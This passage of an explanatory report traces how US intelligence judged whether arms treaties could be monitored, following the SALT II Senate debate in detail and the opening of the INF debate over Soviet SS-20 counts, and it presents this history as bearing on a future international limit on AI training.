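# Intelligence judgments on monitoring arms treaties in the US Senate, and what they imply for AI limits

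## How US intelligence judges whether a treaty can be monitored

Countries that agree to limit or ban particular weapons need a way to check that the others are complying. In the United States, the intelligence agencies judge before ratification how well they could monitor a treaty, and senators weigh that judgment when they vote. Senators received such judgments on the SALT II treaty of 1979, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 and the New START treaty of 2010. Each time, some limits were judged easy to check and others hard, and senators with access to the same classified material reached opposite conclusions. An international limit on training AI models would raise a similar question, since a state could try to train one in secret.

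The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent before a president can ratify a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a new treaty goes first to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or take no action. A treaty that the committee does not act on stays before the Senate from one Congress to the next. The final vote is on a "resolution of ratification", to which senators can attach conditions by simple majority. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. The president's party held fewer than 67 seats in all four cases, so each treaty needed votes from outside the president's party.

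### Monitoring and verification

The officials who do the work distinguish "monitoring" from "verification", though people often use the words as synonyms. In monitoring, intelligence agencies collect and analyse information about what a treaty partner is doing. Verification is the policy decision, based on monitoring, about whether the partner is complying and whether the United States can know that well enough. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* draws the same distinction, describing verification as a judgment made at the political level.

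The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) gives an example of the difference between observing an activity and judging whether it breaks a treaty. START, signed in 1991, was the first treaty to cut the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union. It banned "concealment measures" but exempted "concealment practices" at missile bases, and it defined neither term. Analysts could therefore describe a cover over a Soviet missile base with complete confidence from a satellite photograph and still not know whether it broke the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* calls the later stage of judging compliance "evaluation" and treats it as political, because leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity matters and what risk they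 will accept.

The boundary is hardest to hold before a treaty exists. In *Strategic Arms Limitation and Intelligence*, a talk to government officials during the first SALT negotiations, Richard Helms, then head of the CIA, insisted that the agency was neither for nor against an arms treaty. He was uneasy that CIA officers were spending years on committees where departments fought over policy. But he said the CIA had "an inescapable responsibility" on one policy matter, which was judging whether the United States could monitor a given limit by its own means. That judgment can keep a provision out of a treaty, so it affects policy even when the analysts have no preference about the outcome.

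### The basic tools

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars, seismic stations and signal interception, which it can use without the other side's help. They are good at counting large, distinctive objects. Helms told the officials that satellites could count missile silos and aircraft, but that nobody had found a way to tell from 100 miles up how many warheads a missile carried.

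In on-site inspections, each side sends people to the other's bases and factories, on terms the treaty sets. Moscow refused useful inspections throughout the SALT years. The INF Treaty was the first US-Soviet arms treaty to provide for extensive inspections on both countries' territory.

Telemetry is the set of measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. A listener can use it to work out what the missile can do. Data on fuel flow, for instance, help show its range and the weight it can carry. The country testing the missile can encrypt its telemetry, so several treaties have rules about encryption.

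### Who does what

The formal product is a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question. The Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), who headed both the CIA and the intelligence community, was responsible for it until 2005, when the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) took over the community role.

Several agencies contribute to these judgments. For the INF Treaty, the CIA's Arms Control Intelligence Staff coordinated the briefings to the Senate, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1989). The Defense Intelligence Agency (the Pentagon's own service), the National Security Agency (which intercepts signals) and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research also took part.

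The Foreign Service Journal (2009) explained that the law requires a formal verification assessment with every arms treaty that goes to the Senate. The State Department's verification bureau drafts it and the Secretary of State signs it. The Senate separately asks the intelligence community for a monitoring assessment. Senators therefore receive one assessment from the people who would monitor the treaty and another from an administration that has already signed it and wants it approved.

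In the Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee has formal charge of the treaty, and the Armed Services Committee looks at the military side. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (the Senate Intelligence Committee) reports to both, and to the full Senate, on whether the intelligence agencies can monitor the treaty. The Senate created it on 19 May 1976, after senators had approved the first SALT agreements in 1972. The committee's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) says that Congress did not get the intelligence on Soviet compliance with SALT I because there was no oversight committee to receive it. For a time, some executive branch officials who needed reports of possible violations did not get them either.

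### One estimate, step by step

The committee's 1992 report on START, which is not one of the four treaties, gives an unusually full public account of how US intelligence makes an estimate.

Analysts begin by breaking the treaty text into separate provisions. START allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Of those warheads, no more than 1,540 could be on 154 heavy land-based missiles and no more than 1,100 on mobile missiles. The treaty also capped the combined weight that the missiles could lift. Each number creates at least one monitoring task. The warhead ceiling creates two, since someone must count the missiles and then decide how many warheads to credit to each. Defining terms also takes a surprising amount of work. Helms recalled that once negotiators agree to limit "strategic bombers", somebody asks whether size, weight or range makes a bomber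 strategic, and then where to start measuring the range.

The analysts next match each task to the sources that could cover it. Satellites do most of the counting of missile silos, submarines and bombers, because these are large and hard to hide. Telemetry showed how many warheads a type of missile released in tests, and so how many to credit to every missile of that type. Neither source could show how many warheads a particular missile was carrying. In September 1990 the Soviet Union declared that all its deployed SS-N-18 submarine missiles carried only three warheads, and the DCI acknowledged that the agencies could not tell whether this was true. To check individual missiles, the treaty gave the United States ten warhead inspections a year, which would help over time, mainly with missiles in silos.

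Analysts then imagine ways to cheat. The START scenarios included secretly building mobile missiles and storing them at unknown sites, and putting warheads back on missiles that had been declared to carry fewer. For each of the warhead scenarios, the estimate weighed how feasible it was, what the cheater would gain and how likely the United States was to notice. In 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had suggested making such exercises more realistic by having technical experts from outside the agencies design the evasion. The experts would be told roughly as much about US intelligence collection as Moscow probably knew.

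During the SALT II debate, Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman noted in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979) that a new weapon passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and that the United States could watch every stage except research. If it had only an even chance of detecting the weapon at each of the other four stages, the chance of missing it at all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. This calculation assumes that the four chances are independent, which is optimistic, because a state that has learned to hide its tests may well have learned to hide its factories. Extra copies of a missile already in service need only production and deployment, so the chance of missing them would be higher, at 0.25.

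Helms said that an estimate had to include how soon the United States would detect a forbidden programme after it started, as well as the probability of detecting it. At the time, the estimate for mobile missiles was as long as a year or so.

The military judges whether a given amount of cheating would matter. In 1992 the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered the military significance of the START cheating scenarios minimal, but declined to state how many hidden missiles would be significant. This dissatisfied the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which would have preferred the Chiefs to specify which types and levels of cheating mattered, ideally before the analysts published their scenarios. The DCI judged that the Soviet Union had not run a large programme to store "several hundred or more" undeclared missiles. The committee's complaint was fair, because without a threshold from the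 military, senators could not tell whether a smaller number was tolerable.

US intelligence then grades its confidence in monitoring each provision, usually as high, moderate or low. For START, the grades ranged from "virtual certainty" for the number of deployed silo-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers to "questionable" for mobile missiles in storage. A grade describes how uncertain the monitoring is, not how much a violation would matter.

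Agencies that disagree with the majority record their dissent in the estimate. The committee singled out the START estimate for its straightforward discussion of how agencies differed on some major issues, but the public version omits what the differences were and which agencies held which views.

The Senate hears both kinds of judgment. On START, the DCI told senators that some areas would be "problematic" but that the agencies could monitor most aspects of the treaty well. The administration's chief negotiator, working from the same estimate, assured them that the treaty as a whole was effectively verifiable. The negotiator was confident partly because officials did not think that Russia, after the Soviet collapse, was able or inclined to cheat. The committee agreed, and added that the same monitoring limitations would have worried it much more if the Soviet Union had still been united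 and aggressive.

### What reaches senators, and what reaches the public

Nearly all of this material is secret. For START, the committee's staff reviewed several hundred documents, and the committee held two closed hearings in July 1992. It then wrote a classified report of more than 160 pages and published a short set of findings. The classified report on the INF Treaty was 350 pages long. The public findings on SALT II fill five printed pages, and the committee strongly encouraged senators to read the classified text in order to understand those findings.

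The public learned even less about the judgments on New START. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, and vice chair, Christopher Bond, sent classified letters to their colleagues on Foreign Relations. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) notes only that senators could read the letters in the Office of Senate Security. Feinstein and Bond reached opposite conclusions, and both referred colleagues to their own letters. Feinstein told the Senate that the agencies could monitor Russian activities under the treaty effectively (Congressional Record, 2010). Bond had at first been inclined to support the treaty, but said in *New START Treaty* (2010) that classified intelligence had made this impossible.

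Later releases have filled in only part of the record. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1979) obtained a declassified transcript of one closed hearing on SALT I compliance within three weeks. But the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), on the resources needed for INF monitoring, came out only in 2012, with 178 pages withheld. Outsiders assessing these judgments must rely mostly on summaries, testimony and what senators chose to say on the floor.

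| Treaty and year of signature | What it limited | Main monitoring document | Senate outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1979 | Long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, down to 2,250 on each side, with restrictions on new and improved types | Senate Intelligence Committee report, classified, with public findings (October 1979) | No floor vote; President Carter asked for a delay in January 1980 |
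| INF Treaty, 1987 | All US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km (a complete ban) | Senate Intelligence Committee report, classified, with unclassified key findings (1988) | Consent, 93–5, May 1988 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions, of any size | Classified intelligence assessments, which senators described in debate | Defeat, 48–51, October 1999 |
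| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, on each side | Classified National Intelligence Estimate (2010) | Consent, 71–26, December 2010 |

Senators in these debates held four views of how a hedged estimate should affect their vote. Some, most clearly in the SALT II debate, thought it was enough to catch cheating on a scale that matters. The main question in the INF debate was whether a ban needs an agreed starting count of the weapons to be destroyed. Opponents of the test ban argued that a limit must be checkable at its exact threshold, however low that is. Supporters of New START compared the treaty with having no treaty.

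## SALT II in 1979 and the view that catching significant cheating is enough

Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. With no on-site inspections, the United States would have to check Soviet compliance mainly with satellites, radars and listening posts. Carter's officials did not claim that these could catch every violation. They argued that the United States only needed to discover significant cheating in time to respond.

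Congress had made the administration explain this position before the treaty was finished. Under a 1977 law, Paul Warnke, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, sent a report on verification to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in February 1978. Warnke conceded that some Soviet cheating might go undetected, but said it would not change the strategic balance. If the Soviets cheated enough to change it, he said, the United States would find out in time to respond.

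The argument relied partly on the size of the forces. Each side could keep 2,250 launchers and bombers, so ten hidden missiles would add less than half a percent to the Soviet total. A cheater would have to hide many more to gain much, and a larger programme is harder to hide. Warnke also relied on US weapons research and industry, which could offset a modest Soviet gain once the United States learned of it. Some uncertainty was therefore acceptable, as long as the treaty did not restrict these US programmes too tightly.

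In the Mershon Center paper on SALT II, Milburn and Watman defined verification as adequate if timely discovery was likely enough to deter a significant violation. They thought that verification was worth no more than the benefits of the treaty it protected, and that its purpose was not to win technical legal points. In their view, Washington would not need courtroom proof before acting. It could demand an explanation for anything suspicious, and an evasive answer would itself be evidence.

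This standard outlasted the Carter administration. In 1978 a senator challenged the proposed treaty using calculations by Paul Nitze, a former official, of how many US missile silos the Soviet Union could destroy. By December 1987 Nitze was advising President Reagan on arms control and defending the INF Treaty. In an address that survives in CIA files, he defined "effective verification" as being sure that the other side had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", and being able to detect such a violation in time to respond. That ability would also deter violations. Warnke had written "adequate" where Nitze said "effective", but the test was nearly the same. Neither statement included a number for how much cheating would be significant.

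### Turner's letter to Church

Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, had given senators the details of US monitoring in closed hearings. On 1 August 1979 he sent Frank Church, the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, a short statement that Church could make public. *The SALT II Treaty* (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 1979) records that Church read it aloud the next day and introduced it as Turner's conclusions on the treaty's "verifiability", but Turner had written only about monitoring. In April Turner had refused to tell reporters whether the United States could verify the treaty, because he considered that a political question. *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues* (Burt, 1979) reports that White House aides thought he was defining his job too narrowly.

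The substance of the CIA (1979) letter is in two sentences. In the first, Turner wrote that "during the period of the SALT II Treaty" the agencies would be able to monitor most of its provisions. This was a forecast, because the treaty would run until the end of 1985 and Warnke's earlier report had said that its monitoring judgments assumed planned as well as existing equipment. Turner did not say which provisions "most" included. He based the judgment on his secret testimony, so the public could not examine his reasons.

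Turner then said the agencies could monitor these provisions "well enough to provide confidence that the Soviets cannot gain a substantial strategic advantage". He was applying the significant-cheating standard, and did not promise to detect every violation, or even most. Applying that standard required him to go beyond monitoring. An intelligence agency can estimate how many extra missiles the Soviet Union could hide, but whether that many would give it a substantial advantage is a military and political question, close to the kind Turner had declined to answer in April.

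In the second sentence, Turner conceded that there were a "few provisions that we cannot monitor with this degree of confidence". He could not offer confidence that the agencies would catch cheating on these provisions before it brought a substantial advantage. He wrote instead that he believed the Soviet view of "risks versus gains" would make such cheating unattractive. This was a judgment about motive, which satellites could not confirm, and it could be wrong if Soviet leaders underestimated US monitoring or doubted that Washington would react.

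Malcolm Toon, the US ambassador in Moscow, had made a stronger claim a week earlier. He had withheld support for the treaty until officials in Washington briefed him on verification. He then told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that no militarily significant violation could go undetected. Turner, who ran the agencies that would detect violations, allowed for exceptions.

Turner's judgment about motive deserved to be taken seriously. Warnke's report had noted that US analysts would call a detection chance of slightly less than 50 percent "low confidence", while a Soviet planner would probably see it as "high risk". If the planner gains G from undetected cheating, loses L if caught, and is caught with probability p, cheating is worthwhile on average only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. When p is 0.45, the gain has to be more than about 0.82 times the loss. A planner who expected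 the treaty to collapse and the United States to build more weapons would probably not take that risk for a few dozen missiles, but the same risk might not deter one who expected only a diplomatic complaint.

John McCloy, who had coordinated US arms control policy in the early 1960s, also doubted that Moscow would cheat. He told the senators that the treaty's main benefit to the Soviet Union was recognition as America's equal, and asked why it would risk losing that by cheating and getting caught.

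Still, Warnke had assured the same committee that the United States did not rely on Soviet intentions or political incentives to assess verification. Turner's letter offered no assurance beyond these for the few difficult provisions. Deterrence also works less well against steps whose legality is debatable, because the penalty is likely to be small. After studying the SALT I record, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence expected Moscow to push any advantage that the ambiguities in SALT II might allow.

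### Why silos are easier to count than missiles are to measure

Warnke divided the monitoring work into counting, measuring and watching for banned activities. Counting silos was the easiest task. A silo is large, takes a long time to build and stays where it is, so if clouds hide it one day, a satellite can photograph it later. Milburn and Watman noted that satellites could also count submarines at the yards that built them and spot missiles on their way to bases.

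Analysts relied largely on flight tests, which last only minutes, to work out how far a missile could fly and how much it could carry, because a photograph of its silo shows neither. They used radar to track the missile's path and acceleration, infrared sensors to observe its exhaust, and telemetry to learn how fast it burned fuel.

SALT II required precise measurements. As Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979) explained, a change of more than 5 percent in certain characteristics of an existing intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) would make it a "new" missile, and each side could have only one new type. If an existing missile weighed 100 tonnes at launch, for example, a modified version weighing 106 tonnes would count as new, but one weighing 104 tonnes would not. Analysts whose estimates could be wrong by 10 tonnes could not reliably tell the two versions apart.

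The United States had already misjudged Soviet missiles under SALT I. That agreement contained safeguards that the United States thought would stop either side from replacing light ICBMs with heavy ones. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the Soviet Union got around them by fitting the much larger SS-19 into a slightly enlarged silo for the SS-11, an older light missile. An accurate count of silos would not have revealed this change. Senator Jake Garn, one of the critics, put the payload of one version of the SS-11 at 1,500 pounds and that of its replacements at 7,000 to 8,000 in *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*, a speech from the spring of 1979.

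The other surprise was the SS-N-8, a submarine missile with a longer range than US intelligence had expected. In SALT I the United States had let the Soviet Union have more missile submarines, on the grounds that geography put Soviet submarines at a disadvantage. A longer-range missile reduced that disadvantage, which weakened the justification for the larger Soviet fleet.

Garn called the replacement of light missiles with heavier ones a violation. The committee described both cases as intelligence surprises. Whether or not they were violations, they are a problem for the view that catching significant cheating is enough, because the military balance can shift through steps that the treaty permits or that the other side does not admit are cheating. The committee recommended that analysts study what Soviet negotiators had tried to protect in the talks, since this might offer clues about future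 weapons. It wanted them then to draw up "warning signs" to alert them when a programme took an unexpected turn. It also wanted periodic competing analyses by experts with different views.

### The lost listening stations in Iran

Measurement became harder in early 1979, when the United States lost two listening stations in the Iranian revolution. According to The Space Review, the CIA set up the first in the late 1950s at the Shah's hunting palace near Behshahr. It soon added a second and began collecting telemetry from Tyuratam, a major Soviet missile test range.

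Paul Bennett of the Union of Concerned Scientists supported the treaty but acknowledged that losing the Iranian stations mattered. In *The Battle Over Verification* (Bennett and Kupperman, 1979), a pair of opposing essays, he wrote that the stations had followed Soviet missiles at low altitude and provided important clues about new types. Similar stations in Turkey were older and farther away, and missed some of this data. But Bennett pointed out that satellites could still photograph missiles before launch, and that a powerful radar in Alaska's Aleutian Islands could track the warheads as they came down.

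In April the press reported Turner's secret testimony that the United States could not fully replace the stations until 1984. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, responded with a public statement, which The New York Times printed in *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979). Brown agreed that full recovery would take until 1983 or 1984, but estimated that the United States could recover enough to verify SALT II in about a year. A CIA spokesman gave Burt a similar account, explaining that much of what the stations collected had nothing to do with the treaty. Brown's estimate for verification was therefore compatible with Turner's estimate for full replacement. The White House was still annoyed with Turner for raising doubts, and accused hostile senators of leaking a distorted version of the testimony.

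Brown also argued that the one-year gap would not be decisive. Each new or modified Soviet ICBM would need about 20 flight tests over several years, and the United States could judge the missile from the whole series even if it missed some flights. The arithmetic supports this if the misses are random. If monitors had only a one-in-four chance of getting good data from each flight, the chance of getting no good data from any of the 20 flights would be 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3 percent.

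But the misses might not be random. If no remaining station could observe the first part of a flight from Tyuratam, 20 tests would leave the same gap 20 times. This was the stronger part of Garn's objection. Garn, a member of the Intelligence Committee, had received secret briefings on the proposed substitutes and called the claim that they could replace the stations "a lie". He said geography and technical problems ruled out full replacement before 1984, a year before the treaty would expire. U-2 spy planes, which the administration was considering, could not carry a large enough antenna. Secrecy rules prevented Garn from publishing the evidence and the administration from fully answering him in public.

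Time reported that Brown told senators in July it was "inconceivable" that the Soviet Union could develop, test and deploy a new ICBM without the United States noticing. His statement was a strong answer to the fear of an entirely secret missile, but it did not settle whether analysts could tell a 4 percent change in an existing missile from a 6 percent change, the sort of measurement the new-missile rule required.

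### Encrypted test data

The Soviet Union had also begun to encode some of its telemetry. SALT II allowed each side to encode test data except where doing so impeded verification of the treaty. In *Engineer Memoirs*, an officer who refused to support SALT II called this rule a "Catch 22". Analysts who cannot read a signal may be unable to show that it contains the measurements they need.

*U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* reports that some officials complained that Turner had exaggerated the importance of the data and hurt the chances of a treaty. Senator John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat whose judgment on verification many colleagues trusted, sided with Turner. He said that Brown "tends to minimize the importance of telemetry", while analysts considered it essential.

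A rule on encoding test data could not guarantee access to it. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979) reported that the Soviet Union was developing a way to record the data on board a missile and parachute the tapes to the ground, which would leave less of a signal to intercept. Radar and infrared sensors would still work, but they could not supply everything that telemetry did.

### The critics' case and the replies

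Garn's best general argument was that the United States had no idea how often Soviet concealment had succeeded. It had photographs of covers over submarines and missile silos, but "we won't find the good ones". A good record of catching violations is therefore weak evidence of good monitoring. Soviet planners had also learned more about what they had to hide from. A former CIA trainee had sold Moscow the technical manual for an advanced US spy satellite for $3,000, and Garn said that more than 13 copies of the manual had been missing for over a year and a half.

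Supporters replied that covers over a few sites cannot hide a large missile force because, as Milburn and Watman had calculated, each stage from testing to deployment brings another chance of detection. Warnke added that breaking several limits at once would make detection more likely. If the United States had a 40 percent chance of detecting each of three violations, its chance of detecting at least one would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. This answered Garn better than any list of past successes, because it started from the physical difficulty of cheating. But like Milburn and Watman's figure, the 78 percent holds only if the chances of detection are independent, and they may not be, because knowledge of a US satellite might help the Soviet Union hide all three violations.

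Supporters also had evidence that complaints could work. In 1972 the two countries had set up the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss possible violations, and it had completed 15 sessions by September 1979. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that Soviet concealment stopped expanding when the United States pressed the issue in the commission, but it expected nearly all existing concealment practices to continue. The commission met in private. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner, said that privacy helped the two sides speak candidly, but acknowledged that it conflicted with the American preference for openness. It also left voters with little basis for deciding whether Garn or the administration was right about the SALT I record.

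Glenn worried mainly about missile performance. According to the record of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, he told Secretary of State Cyrus Vance in early 1978 that Moscow might, for example, test a missile that released four or five warheads, as the rules allowed, when it was designed to carry 50 or 75. Vance doubted that any military would risk depending on a system it had never tested. His answer is convincing for an attack on hardened silos, which demands great accuracy, but less so for a crude attack on cities.

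Unlike Garn, Glenn wanted to vote for the treaty. He considered asking for unencoded Soviet test data, for advance notice of all ICBM tests, and for Congress to be told whenever the United States complained to the commission. Advance notice would let the Pentagon put ships, planes and satellites in position, which would partly make up for the loss of the Iranian stations. The administration feared that Moscow would reject such changes and that the whole treaty would have to be renegotiated. In October the Foreign Relations Committee voted down two of Glenn's proposals, one against interference with US monitoring of test data and one, which lost 10–5, for advance notice. Guidry (1979) reported in *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* that Glenn was disappointed but still hoped to support the treaty if the United States could rebuild its monitoring capability.

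Charles Kupperman of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that opposed the treaty, objected to the whole approach in his essay in Bennett and Kupperman. Confidence in catching significant cheating depends on accurate intelligence estimates, and Kupperman said these had often been wrong about the number and quality of Soviet weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence confirmed that the agencies had made errors, sometimes overestimating Soviet deployments and sometimes underestimating them. It also found that estimates had improved since 1970 because of better equipment and analysis.

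### What the Intelligence Committee found

The committee published its findings in October 1979. It judged that, "under current Soviet practices", the United States could monitor most of the counting limits with high or high-moderate confidence. Limits on the qualities of weapons were "far more difficult" to monitor because this depended on many collection systems working together. The committee judged that most of these limits presented some problems but could "on balance" be monitored with high to moderate confidence. It had only low confidence in the monitoring of some provisions, which the public findings do not identify.

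The committee warned that the Soviet Union could weaken US monitoring by changing its practices. Some changes, such as deliberate concealment, would be serious violations, but the treaty would permit others. Even permitted changes might lower confidence in monitoring the counting limits, and several together could greatly complicate the monitoring of weapon qualities. The grades could therefore fall during the life of the treaty even if the Soviet Union complied with it.

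The committee traced part of the problem to the negotiations. US negotiators had given monitoring a high priority in most cases, but they had left some provisions imprecise, partly as a trade-off and partly because both countries wanted room to develop their own weapons. The treaty also did not specify which collection systems counted as national technical means, and it allowed some measures short of "deliberate concealment" that could hinder monitoring.

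Yet the committee concluded that, overall, SALT II would make it easier to monitor the Soviet forces it limited. Without a treaty, Moscow would be free to conceal as much as it liked. This conclusion was a comparison with having no treaty, not a finding that monitoring under SALT II was good enough.

In its statement of 5 October, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), the White House said that the committee's findings "speak for themselves" and that they confirmed the treaty was adequately verifiable, although the committee had not used the words "adequately verifiable". The White House cited the finding that SALT II would improve monitoring and the warning about concealment without a treaty, but left out the low-confidence provisions and the effect of changed Soviet practices. It told senators that the verification issue had been "satisfactorily resolved". An opponent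 could quote the omitted passages just as accurately, and those alone would make the treaty look unsafe.

Senators had already drawn different conclusions from the committee's secret work. In July an observer said that its 14-volume study could be "taken either way", according to *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979). Joseph Biden, a Delaware Democrat, concluded from the study that the treaty was verifiable. Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican and the committee's vice chair, agreed but still intended to vote no. Glenn read the study and remained undecided.

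The committee also asked for a detailed secret annex to the monitoring reports that the Senate would receive every six months, and it wanted monitoring to be well funded. It called parts of the US reconnaissance system "fragile" and said they needed backups during the treaty period. It said collection, processing and analysis should all have "a very high budget priority", without arbitrary limits on spending. It wanted more analysts to work on SALT, but not at the expense of work on other Soviet activities or other countries. Good monitoring in 1985 would therefore depend partly on budgets that Congress had not yet passed. Cost had already been an issue with the Iranian stations. Burt noted reports that Turner had earlier vetoed proposals to replace them with satellites.

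The committee wrote that detecting a violation would be "of little consequence" if the United States lacked the will to pursue it. The same applies to the significant-cheating standard, since early warning is useful only if leaders respond to it.

### Why the treaty never reached a vote

By late July some of the worry about verification had eased, and senators were arguing more about military spending and the balance of forces. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whose vote both sides considered crucial, wanted real growth of 4 to 5 percent in the defence budget in return for his support. Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, objected that the treaty let Soviet missiles carry far more weight than American ones. Brown replied that the treaty gave each side some advantages and that these balanced out (Kaiser, 1979, *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel*). To show the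 treaty's value, Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat who supported it, got Brown to say that the Soviet Union might deploy 13,000 to 18,000 nuclear weapons by 1985 without the treaty, but would deploy 9,500 with it.

Robert Byrd, the Senate's Democratic leader, endorsed the treaty in October and predicted a vote before the end of the year. A Senate source told Guidry that the result was "too close to call". The Foreign Relations Committee issued its report on 19 November, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, before the Senate could vote. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. It never returned to the floor, so Glenn never had to decide whether the monitoring was good enough.

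## The INF Treaty in 1988 and the view that a ban needs an agreed starting count

Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Both countries had three years to destroy all the ground-launched missiles it banned, and could not build more. When they signed, the two governments exchanged lists of 1,836 Soviet missiles and 859 American ones. NATO worried most about the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 km. The Soviet Union declared about 650 of them.

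Jesse Helms, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, thought this number was a serious weakness in the treaty. US intelligence agencies disagreed about how many SS-20s existed, and some analysts believed there were hundreds more than Moscow had declared. If they were right, the Soviet Union could destroy every declared missile in front of American inspectors and still have hundreds left, while the United States would have none.

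The number of hidden missiles is the number that exist minus the number declared. Inspectors could confirm that the Soviet Union had destroyed 650 missiles, but they could not learn from this how many it had built. If analysts' estimate of the total was uncertain by 500 missiles before the destruction began, it would be just as uncertain afterwards. This problem was less serious for SALT II, which left each side with a large force.

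A ban does make violations easier to prove than a limit does. Once the destruction was complete, a single SS-20 in a satellite photograph would prove a violation, whereas under a limit of 100 missiles analysts would have to find and count more than 100. The administration gave this as a reason for relaxing its inspection demands in 1987. The United States could therefore recognise a violation without an agreed starting count, but it needed one to judge how reassuring it was to find no hidden missiles.

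### How many SS-20s there were

Most of the American estimates became public through leaks. Peter Samuel reported them in the New York City Tribune, a conservative daily, and the clippings are in the file released as the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988).

| Who made the estimate | SS-20 missiles | Compared with the declared 650 | How it became public |
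|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550 to 600 | 50 to 100 fewer | Leak to Samuel |
| CIA and State Department, early 1988 | 700 | 50 more | Leak to Samuel |
| Draft National Intelligence Estimate, 1988 | 950 | 300 more | Leak to Samuel |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | 1,000 to 1,200 | 350 to 550 more | Leak to Samuel; Jesse Helms's memo to colleagues also put the DIA figure near or above 1,000 |
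| Some analysts' highest figure | 2,250 | 1,600 more | Helms's memo |

The leaked figures may be only roughly right. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Helms was accusing Moscow of hiding 165 to 300 missiles, and traced the charge to a past DIA estimate. But 300 fits the draft NIE's total of 950, not the range of 1,000 to 1,200 that Samuel attributed to the DIA. Either the DIA had changed its estimate or one of the reports was wrong. Administration officials publicly confirmed that the two agencies disagreed. They said the CIA's estimate was lower than the DIA's, and that this was why they believed the Soviet declaration.

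Some confirmation also exists that the draft National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) supported Helms. At a hearing on 25 January 1988, an aide to Helms handed Secretary of State George Shultz a top-secret document. Shultz declined to open it and said that it appeared to be quotations from classified intelligence. William Webster, the Director of Central Intelligence, then wrote to Helms that the information came from a recent draft of an NIE and that the final wording might differ slightly. The letter showed that the quotations were genuine, but did not publicly confirm the figure of 950.

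The CIA's estimates could support either side. Before the Soviet declaration, the CIA thought there were fewer than 650 SS-20s. A government that planned to hide missiles and knew the CIA's estimate would have had little reason to declare more. But the CIA raised its estimate to 700 only after seeing the Soviet number, so the new estimate was not independent evidence that the declaration was honest.

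### Why the agencies differed

Analysts could count SS-20 launchers fairly well but could not count the missiles. Reason's *Trust But Verify*, an opinion article, explained that analysts counted the sheds at Soviet bases and assumed they held missiles. Outside the sheds, they saw only closed canisters. When US negotiators asked for a photograph of the missile itself, a Soviet general replied that the Americans would never see an SS-20 out of its canister. Moscow relented and sent a picture on the morning of the signing.

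An SS-20 launcher could fire one missile and then load another. The total number of missiles therefore depended on how many reloads the Soviet Union had built:

total missiles = launchers × (1 + reloads per launcher) + spares for tests and repairs

Samuel gave the administration's count of deployed missiles as 441, one for each launcher. This is consistent with the Defense Department estimate in the Reason article of 1,323 warheads, or three per missile. One reload per launcher would bring the total to 882, and adding the 200 to 300 missiles that Samuel said were in storage would raise it to about 1,080 to 1,180, close to the top of the DIA's range. Four reloads per launcher would bring the total to 2,205, close to the highest figure in Helms's memo. The Soviet declaration implies 209 missiles beyond the first 441, or about one for every two launchers.

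So analysts could agree on the number of launchers and still differ by more than a thousand missiles. The Pentagon had long reported at least one reload per launcher, and administration officials warning about the Soviet threat had emphasised that the SS-20 could reload and fire again. Helms's supporters asked why the same officials now accepted a number that left half the launchers without a reload. The question was fair, but a launcher's ability to fire twice does not show that the Soviets built a second missile for it. Helms's memo conceded that 2,250 was "a derived number", but called the underlying assumptions reasonable.

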